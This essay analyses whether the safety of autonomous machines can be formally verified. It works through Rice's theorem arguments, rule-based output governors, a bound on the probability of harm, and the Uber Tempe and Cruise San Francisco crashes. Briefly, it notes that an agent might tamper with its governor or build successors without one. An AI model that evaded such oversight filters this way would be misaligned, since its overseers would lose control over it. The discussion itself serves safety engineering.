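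Suppose a warehouse robot has a heat sensor and stores the belief "bad" when the sensor detects a fire close by. The checker will find a run in which the robot drives into a burning aisle and stores this belief, so the robot fails. Every robot with the sensor fails, however carefully it drives, because the checker tries every combination of percepts, including a fire that breaks out right beside the robot. If the engineers remove the sensor, the program can no longer acquire the belief, so the robot passes, even though it will still drive into the burning aisle. The rule about intentions doesn't prevent this, because it forbids a goal only if the program believes that the goal will lead to something bad, and a program that never connects driving with fire has no such belief.

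Engineers can close part of this gap with a better specification. They can require that the robot drive only when it believes the way is clear. A robot without the sensor then has to stand still, unless somebody has stored the belief "clear" in its memory from the start. The language also has an operator P, which is true of whatever the environment, real or simulated, is currently presenting to the program. Engineers can use P to require that the robot believe the way is clear only while it has a percept to that effect, which rules out the built-in belief. But no formula about a program's memory and inputs can rule out a sensor that reports a clear aisle when the aisle is on fire.

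### Good histories and Rice's theorem

Jilk argues that no general procedure can verify the behaviour of the whole machine, even if people judge the machine only by its actions and ignore the effects of those actions.

In his model, the agent takes an action yₖ in each cycle k and then receives a percept xₖ, which is whatever its sensors deliver. After n cycles it has the history

y₁x₁y₂x₂…yₙxₙ

H is the set of all possible histories, including the empty history e, before anything has happened. The set G contains the histories that people consider good. For a robot that must never press a certain red button, G contains every history without a button press. Jilk calls G trivial if it is empty or contains every history. He calls it viable if it meets two conditions, which he intends as a guarantee that an agent can always stay good:

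1. The empty history e is in G.
2. For every history h in G and every percept x, there is an action y such that h followed by y and x is also in G.

A policy P assigns a next action P(h) to each history h. P is always good if, whenever h is in G, h followed by P(h) and any percept x is also in G. According to Jilk's theorem, if G is viable and nontrivial, no program can decide for every policy whether it is always good.

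The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The reason is Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose at least one always-good program exists, and call it P. Take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q to the end and then behaves like P. If Q stops, the new program is always good. If Q runs forever, the new program never takes an action, so it is not always good. A procedure for recognising always-good programs would therefore determine whether Q stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

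Agents that never freeze can also cause this difficulty. A robot could stand still in each cycle while it runs Q for one more step, then press the red button once Q has stopped. It would respond promptly in every cycle, and it would always be good if and only if Q never stops.

### A game that the agent cannot win

To apply Rice's theorem, Jilk has to show that some policies are always good and some are not. A policy that goes wrong is easy to construct. For one that is always good, he has the agent choose, after each good history, an action that keeps the history good whatever percept comes next. He infers from the second condition of viability that such an action exists. But that condition guarantees only that there is a suitable action for each percept. Different percepts may need different actions, and the agent has to act before it learns which percept is coming.

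A guessing game refutes the inference. In each cycle, the agent calls heads or tails and then sees how a coin lands. Let G contain the histories in which every call matches the coin, so that each action equals the next percept. This G is viable because the empty history contains no wrong call and because, however the coin lands, some call matches it. It is not trivial, because it excludes every history with a wrong call. But no policy is always good, since the coin may land the other way whatever the agent calls. A program that prints "no" and stops therefore correctly decides whether any given policy is always good, so the theorem is false as Jilk states it.

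He defines a condition that would repair this step, but does not include it in the theorem. G is consequence-independent if the last percept makes no difference to whether a history is good. An action that is good for one possible percept is then good for all of them, so the agent can choose it in advance. The red-button rule meets this condition, but the coin game does not.

The proof has another gap, because Rice's theorem is about programs, and a good action may exist even if no program can find it. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the agent must answer "yes" in cycle k if program number k eventually stops and "no" if it does not. This rule doesn't depend on percepts, and every cycle has a right answer. But Turing proved that no program can give the right answer every time. So again no program is always good, and it is easy to decide whether a given program is, because the answer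 is always no.

We can exclude such cases by assuming that some program can tell whether any given history is in G. The agent can then try its possible actions in turn, adding each to the history with an arbitrary percept, until it finds an action that keeps the history in G. If G is also viable and consequence-independent, an always-good program exists and the theorem holds.

The repair barely affects Jilk's own purpose, since he was modelling rules about actions at this point, and he called the result unsurprising. But the repaired theorem does not cover rules about outcomes. The percept after an action is often the first sign of what the action did, and under consequence-independence that percept can never turn a good history into a bad one. The theorem could allow some rules about outcomes under the weaker assumption that, after every good history, a program can find an action that is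 safe whatever happens next, but a car already sliding on ice may have no such action.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) set up the problem in a way that avoids both gaps. Their AI model receives an input and then produces an output, and a program they call the judge decides whether the output is acceptable for that input. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. They conclude that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs, and they stress the word "arbitrary".

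### Particular agents and finite programs

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program is always good. Jilk acknowledges this and gives the easy example of an agent that takes no actions. He objects to the labour such proofs require. Engineers have to redo the proof whenever they change the code, and if the agent learns, the proof has to cover everything it might learn from any series of percepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited microprocessors as complex products whose designs engineers do verify. Jilk answers that a microprocessor's specification stays stable during the work because people have built microprocessors before. Nobody had built a general intelligence, so he expected its specification to keep changing.

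Rice's theorem does not apply to programs with finitely many states either, because a checker can search every state and then stop. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume each run has only finitely many different states, so the theorem does not undermine the proofs about the satellite and the unmanned aircraft. Jilk supposes that Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoid the problem mainly by limiting the decision-maker to abstract symbols and first-order relationships, which are statements about individual things and how they are related. That restriction would not be enough, because first-order logic is itself undecidable.

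Every real computer has a finite memory, so in principle an exhaustive search would settle any question about it. Melo and colleagues apply this to neural networks that do a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge assess each output. This makes the question decidable, but the search is impractical because even a 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. In an earlier version of the article, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they also warn that an agent may call a language model in a loop that never ends, even though each call does. One of their remedies is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps.

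Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that verification remains a problem even for finite systems. He accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but in the worst case no efficient method is likely to exist. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no general algorithm can decide whether a given property holds in all finite configurations. In his view, a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering all of them, because its next version could be any configuration. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

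This conclusion is too strong. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification assumes a method of rewriting that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Engineers can choose a method that never does so. For example, they can let the system rewrite everything except a verified filter on its outputs. If the system cannot alter the filter, it will keep to the rules the filter enforces, however much the rest of it changes.

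Jilk had already considered such a filter, calling it a "deontological governor". (Deontology means judging actions by rules instead of results.) The governor is the last program before the motors. It passes on a proposed action if the action keeps the history in G, and otherwise substitutes one that does. Engineers can verify it once and leave it in place while the rest of the agent learns. Melo and colleagues propose the same arrangement for any model that always halts, with a harmless dummy output replacing whatever the filter rejects.

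The governor has weaknesses of its own. It works only if a program can compute G, and G has to forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the governor. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to have the same one, but this would restrict the kinds of successor the agent could build, and he is not sure that a program could always recognise which actions amount to installing one. Above all, the governor enforces only the rules in G, which somebody has to write.

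### What "kill" means to a machine

People care about what happens to them, so to write G they have to work out which motor movements lead to acceptable results in which circumstances. Jilk thinks they cannot do this with certainty, because models of the physical world and of people are incomplete, and chaotic systems would limit prediction even if the models were complete.

His example is a machine with the rule "never kill a human". He grants that it can always tell humans from other things, but it still needs some representation of killing. If its developers give it a list of methods and instruments, such as weapons and poisons, the list will be incomplete, and a machine that gains something from a death will find a method that is not on it. If they instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", they have to explain "cause", which raises questions about responsibility and about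 how much risk is acceptable. A machine that drives a lorry in the rain makes someone's death slightly more likely, and the rule does not settle whether it may set off.

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, makes a similar point about combat in a passage Jilk quotes. Whether an attack complies with the laws of war may depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant, and perhaps neither people nor machines can settle such questions by an algorithm. Human soldiers also get them wrong. Brundage suggests that these mistakes may come from the limited knowledge and computing power of any finite agent, in which case better engineering would not remove them. He compares the difficulty to the frame problem, the puzzle in artificial intelligence of how a machine can work out which effects of an action matter without checking all the ones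 that don't.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. The operator then steers the robot until it faces the red tower and orders it to go straight. The robot ploughs into the cans because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward can knock things over. The programmers can add this inference, but they will need others for a tower hidden behind another tower, or for one that topples into its neighbour. The more inferences the robot has to check, the longer it takes to decide.

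The operator can also lie. He tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, so it drives into the tower. The programmers make it trust its own sensors, but he then tells it that the owner has given him the tower, and it drives into the tower again. The next version stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order. It soon becomes useless, because some users give such orders by accident and the robot then ignores their explanations.

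In every collision, the robot applies its rule correctly to what it believes. Engineers could prove beforehand that it never chooses an action it believes will knock down a forbidden tower, and the proof would have held each time. Briggs concludes that even a perfect ethical reasoner is not enough, because another part of the robot has to give it the right inputs.

### The reply from the division of labour

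Fisher, Dennis and Webster can accept most of this. Jilk acknowledges in a footnote that they too discuss at length how hard it is to take consequences into account. Their proofs don't cover perception, which they had assigned to other methods.

The best reply to this objection is that a proof about choices can serve as a premise. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that if the rescue robot's sensors are accurate and its motors work, the proof about its choices supports the conclusion that either the robot will find the human or the area is empty. No such conclusion follows from "this component outputs Good", whatever else we know about the machine. The proof is needed as well as the accurate sensors and working motors, because a program whose beliefs are all true can still make bad choices.

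Jilk is therefore right that the proof about choices alone establishes nothing about outcomes, though it does support some conclusions about them when combined with the other premises, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster rightly hold. Jilk accepts that their approach can be useful in a narrow, regulated field, and that careful design can improve the odds even for general intelligence, but he rejects the language of certainty. The value of the proof depends on how much of the danger comes from bad choices rather than from things the other premises assume away.

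### Adding up the chances of harm

A simple inequality makes this dependence explicit. Suppose that an autonomous vehicle sets out on a trip, and that its decision-maker always has at least one safe option. If the trip ends in harm, at least one of the following must have happened:

- D: the decision-maker made a choice that was unsafe according to its own beliefs.
- B: a belief that mattered to the choice was false or missing.
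- E: the vehicle did not carry out the choice correctly.
- U: the choice had an effect that the designers had not foreseen.

If none of these happened, the decision-maker knew everything relevant, chose an option that was safe on that knowledge, and the vehicle carried it out with the expected effects, so there was no harm. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Hence

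P(harm) ≤ P(D) + P(B) + P(E) + P(U)

This holds even if the events are not independent. The assumption about a safe option is needed because in some situations, as in the coin game, any choice may turn out badly. The probability of such situations must also be added to the sum.

If the decision-maker is proved never to make a choice it believes to be unsafe, and the specification covers every kind of harm that matters, then P(D) is zero. The chance of harm is then at most the sum of the other three terms. The figures in this table are invented and give chances per 10,000 trips.

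| Source of harm | Before the proof | After the proof | After the proof, with half the belief errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: unsafe choice given the beliefs | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: false or missing relevant belief | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E: faulty execution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| U: unforeseen effect | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Upper limit on the chance of harm | 55 | 50 | 30 |

With these figures, a completely successful proof lowers the limit by about a tenth, and better perception lowers it by four times as much. The proportions could be very different for another system. The satellite program described earlier contained decision errors that its programmers had missed in testing, and D may be a large part of the total in a program like that.

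Belief errors are likely to dominate in a vehicle that has to interpret its surroundings continually, because they accumulate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trip involves 1,000 judgements that matter for safety, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Adding up these chances shows that the chance of at least one wrong judgement during the trip is at most 1 in 100, or 100 per 10,000.

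The sum is only an upper limit, since most false beliefs do no harm. A vehicle that mistakes a parked van for a lorry will usually still drive around it. A verified decision-maker can also make false beliefs less dangerous. For instance, engineers can specify that it slows down whenever two sensors disagree, and then prove that it does. The sensors will be wrong as often as before, but fewer of their mistakes will end in a collision. So the benefit of verifying choices may be greater than the zero in the table, although the inequality does not measure it.

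To turn the inequality into a guarantee, engineers need actual values for the remaining terms. They can estimate how often a heat sensor misses a fire by lighting fires in front of it. The rate of missing beliefs is harder to estimate, because engineers cannot run trials for a hazard that neither they nor the program has a category for.

They can also calculate probabilities from a model of the surroundings. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) contains a theorem that would let the model checker PRISM do this for a robot together with its environment. The theorem assumes that both the physical environment and the robot's communication with people can be represented as Markov chains, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state. If an operator words an order differently because she remembers being misunderstood an hour ago,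 a Markov chain can represent this only if its state includes that memory. Such a calculation also cannot supply the whole of P(U), because the modellers can include only effects they have thought of.

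## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design did not allow for

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car's software was wrong about where she was going. It then recognised the danger but held back the brakes. The crash involved an error of belief and an error of decision, and verifying decisions, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose, could have caught only the error of decision.

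The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents without assigning blame. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It drove itself along routes Uber had mapped in advance, while an employee in the driver's seat, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. That evening it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk.

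### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to travel along that lane. The software assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary.

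When the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB reconstructed how often the software did this while tracking Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
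| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar first detected the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead. Right after most changes in how it classified her, the software had no earlier positions to use, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If it then classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle twice in a row, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so for about four seconds the software tracked her but found nothing to avoid.

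When she was partly in the car's lane, the software still treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only for a planned right turn at an upcoming junction.

### A belief the software could not form

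According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, people who cross a road away from a crosswalk. The software assigned them no goal, but it could still predict that they would cross by extrapolating from their speed, only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

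*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) provides terms for stating this fault exactly ("doxastic" means relating to belief). Designers fix a finite set of possible beliefs, each describing one or more versions of the situation, with its past and possible futures. A belief formation function selects one belief from the set, based on everything the system has observed so far and its built-in knowledge, and the system acts on that belief. The system can therefore go wrong because the function selects the wrong belief or because the set doesn't contain the right one. In the second case, no observation can lead to the right belief, however good the sensors are.

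In Rakow's main example, a car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will be out of the way in time and the turn is safe. If it is slow, the two cars will collide. The turning car can't observe the other car's speed directly, but it is convinced that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its colour sensor confuses red with blue at a distance, so it starts with a false belief. It moves forward one step, sees the colour correctly, revises its belief and makes the right choice.

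The car can recover because its designers included both slow and fast cars in the set of possible beliefs. If they had included only fast ones, the car would turn in front of a slow car, even with a perfect colour sensor. That choice would be right given its belief, so a proof about its choices would still hold.

Both defects were present in Tempe. The set of possible beliefs was too small, because the system could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object or a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The belief formation function was also poor, because it ignored earlier positions whenever the classification changed. Those positions could have shown her moving sideways towards the car's lane, regardless of how the system classified her.

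Rakow calls a system autonomous-decisive if it always chooses an action that looks best according to its beliefs, and if it does at least as well at its goals as any strategy based directly on the same observations. The second condition rules out systems whose beliefs lose important information from the sensors. Uber's simulation suggests that the software in the crash failed this condition. After the crash, the company ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which allowed for jaywalking and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. According to Uber, this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result rests only on Uber's account, but it indicates that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid her.

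Rakow also proves that a program can check a design for this kind of fault. The engineers supply a model of the surroundings, the goals, the available observations and knowledge, and the set of possible beliefs. The program then determines whether any belief formation function would make the system autonomous-decisive, and constructs one if so. But if the model contains no jaywalkers, the program won't report that the beliefs omit them.

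People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The NTSB found that the company trained its operators to look out for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and that operators routinely met them on the road. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The software had no category for jaywalkers, but since the company already trained operators for them, engineers could have included one in the model and run a check like Rakow's.

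Designers can't represent everything, so they also need a way to decide what to leave out. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, counts a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if nothing can be removed from it without making the system less successful. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down if people want to cross, whatever their number or the colour of their shirts. If the car is also meant to save time, the number matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker. By this test, Uber's designers could safely leave out the colour of Herzberg's coat, but not the possibility that she would cross where there was no crosswalk.

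### One second without emergency braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. If the danger remained and braking within the permitted limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, but did not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

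In Tempe, the one-second suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still travelling at 40.5 mph. The software could no longer avoid a collision within the limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Engineers who wanted to verify this part of the software might start from the rule "if it believes a collision is imminent, it brakes as hard as it can". The procedure is short enough to check by hand. After an emergency begins, there are four possible runs:

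1. The operator takes over within a second.
2. The danger passes, or turns out to be a false alarm.
3. The danger remains, and permitted braking can still prevent the collision.
4. The danger remains, and permitted braking can't prevent it.

The rule fails in every run because the car does not brake hard as soon as it forms the belief. Suppose the engineers relax the rule to allow a one-second delay and make an exception if the operator has taken over or the danger has passed. The first two runs then satisfy it, and so does the third if "as hard as it can" means up to the permitted limits. The fourth run, the one that occurred in Tempe, still fails. A model checker would have reported it as a counterexample even if no one had imagined Herzberg or her bicycle.

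Checking the same rule would have found no fault in the four seconds before the emergency. The rule applied only once the software had determined that a collision was imminent, and it had not yet done so. If Uber had corrected only the braking procedure, the software would have passed the check and still not detected that the pedestrian was crossing until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

How much braking could have helped depends on what "as hard as it can" means. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching 0.71 g would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Within these limits, immediate braking would still have left the car travelling at more than 30 mph when it reached her. But police tests found that the car could brake at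 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time, but it would have been going much more slowly. The rule therefore has to require the hardest braking the car is physically capable of, even if the software permits less.

Uber's engineers would have learned nothing new about this procedure from verification, because they had designed it deliberately. They worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres, and the NTSB accepted that suppressing an action briefly may be reasonable in a system under development. If the engineers had written the one-second delay into the specification, the software would have passed verification. The check is useful only if somebody writes down the stricter rule, so that the company has to justify breaking it.

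The concern about false alarms also shows that engineers can't fully separate the two tasks in Fisher, Dennis and Webster's proposal. A car that brakes as hard as it can whenever it believes a collision is coming is safe only if that belief is seldom false. Uber's engineers did not trust the software's beliefs enough to let it act on them at once, and they could not choose the right decision rule without knowing how reliable those beliefs were. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

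### The operator and the company

The software was only one cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

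The design relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software alerted her only after suppressing braking for one second, not when the suppression began. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. This makes them less likely to notice a failure as the machine improves.

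About five months before the crash, Uber began testing with one operator in each car instead of two. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The recordings they did review between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. The NTSB listed these failings among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

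Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, trying 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Still, this braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency and withheld braking. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved both technical problems and left Volvo's system on.

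The safety of the test depended on several assumptions, including that an attentive operator would take over in an emergency. A verification theorem would call this an environmental assumption. It was false on the night of the crash, and nothing in the car checked it. Uber afterwards put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system as a runtime monitor for the assumption. When the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.

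## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023: a safe rule applied to a false belief

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. The Uber software in Tempe had made errors of both belief and decision, but Cruise's taxi drove on because it applied a sensible rule to a false belief. The accident therefore shows how a system can cause harm even when it chooses correctly given what it believes.

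Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. It published both reports in a filing with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and criticised the taxi's design.

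### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and carried her on its bonnet and roof until she fell in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled the scene.

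| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the taxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the taxi is moving at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; the taxi is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The taxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
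| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's had recognised the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact. It checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked in response to an unidentified object in its lane.

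Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that the taxi would have avoided her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before it hit her, since the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is more convincing, because they typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would probably have hit her too.

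### What the software took the collision to be

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response according to what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the impact seemed. It treated every object except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. Exponent therefore found that the software's trouble recognising the woman did not affect this choice, but the location of the impact did. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop. Because it registered a side impact, it chose the milder response of pulling over and stopping in the outermost lane.

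The software calculated the location from its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the lidar detected little of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the taxi. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software also wrongly determined that the taxi still had to move.

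Given these beliefs, pulling over made sense. A person struck by the side of a car is likely to be beside it rather than underneath. The woman's leg pointed towards the Nissan's lane on the left, so pulling over to the right would have taken the taxi away from someone lying there. A car stopped in a traffic lane can also cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for obstructing streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suggests the criticism may have influenced the design.

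If we leave out severity and the type of object, the rule has only four cases.

| Believed location of impact | Believes it is in an acceptable place to stop | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Front | Yes | Stay |
| Front | No | Stay |
| Side | Yes | Stay |
| Side | No | Pull over |

The first row describes the actual situation, but the software acted as if the last row did. If it had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

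Fisher, Dennis and Webster's rule forbids a system from intending anything it believes will lead to something bad. Cruise's software satisfies this rule because it does not believe, in any of the four cases, that pulling over will drag someone. It also passes the more specific check that it never drives on if it believes the impact was frontal. In the inequality that separated the sources of harm, this harm came from B, a false or missing belief, so a proof that D is zero would not have prevented it.

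### Whether it did the best it could

According to Koopman, Cruise had presented the taxi as doing the best it could in a situation nobody could reasonably have predicted. Fisher, Dennis and Webster make the same defence of the rescue robot that misses a buried survivor. Whether this defence works for the taxi depends on what we count as the information it had.

The defence works if we count only the beliefs that the rule used, but it would then excuse any system that follows its rules, however carelessly it forms its beliefs. It fails once we include everything the sensors recorded. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away until moments before the impact, and one of the taxi's wheels had just run over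 something, which activated the anti-lock brakes. The software did not infer from these signs that someone might be under the car.

The taxi stopped dragging the pedestrian only because a simple runtime monitor was checking the car's own condition. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Koopman reports that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor helped even though it had no information about pedestrians.

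The taxi could also have got more information by waiting, but it stood still for only about a twentieth of a second. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to its cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the taxi had waited about three seconds longer, someone who could recognise the danger would probably have been connected before it moved.

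Exponent writes that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This finding is more credible because it counts against Cruise, which hired Exponent. The driver wouldn't need to know where the woman was, only that she might be under the car. By the standard we apply to human drivers, the taxi should have checked before it moved.

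The defence is also weak on what the taxi did before the collision. While the woman was walking across its lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. Koopman thinks the taxi may have broken this rule. Engineers could check a strict version of it, as Webster and colleagues checked the Rules of the Air, by requiring that the car never accelerate while it believes a pedestrian is crossing its lane. Cruise's software would have failed this check, even though its beliefs about the woman were correct then.

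### Writing down a duty to look

Koopman recommends that a vehicle should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, is unambiguous. Since this limits when the vehicle may act, engineers can write it as a requirement on the decision-maker. In the notation of Dennis and colleagues, with ∧ for "and", a first version is

□((B collided ∧ A set_off) ⇒ B clear)

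This means that if the system believes it has had a collision, it sets off from a standstill only when it believes the space beneath and around it is clear. The formula restricts setting off rather than moving, so that the car can still brake to a stop after the impact.

The formula doesn't refer to the front or side of the car, so it protects a person underneath even if the software is wrong about where the impact was. The software still has to detect the collision, but that is easier than locating the impact, and Cruise's software did detect this one.

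But a careless program could satisfy the formula by believing that the space is clear whenever it is tracking nobody there. After the impact the taxi was tracking nobody, so it would still have dragged her. Engineers need a second requirement, which uses the operator P for current percepts:

□(B clear ⇒ P seen_clear)

The percept "seen_clear" has to come from sensors that cover the whole space, or from a person who has looked. If the car's sensors cannot see underneath it, it has to ask someone. A third requirement prevents it from simply standing there without ever asking:

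□(B collided ⇒ ◇(B clear ∨ A call_operator))

If the system believes it has had a collision, it must eventually either believe that the space is clear or call an operator. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so engineers would have to add a time limit separately.

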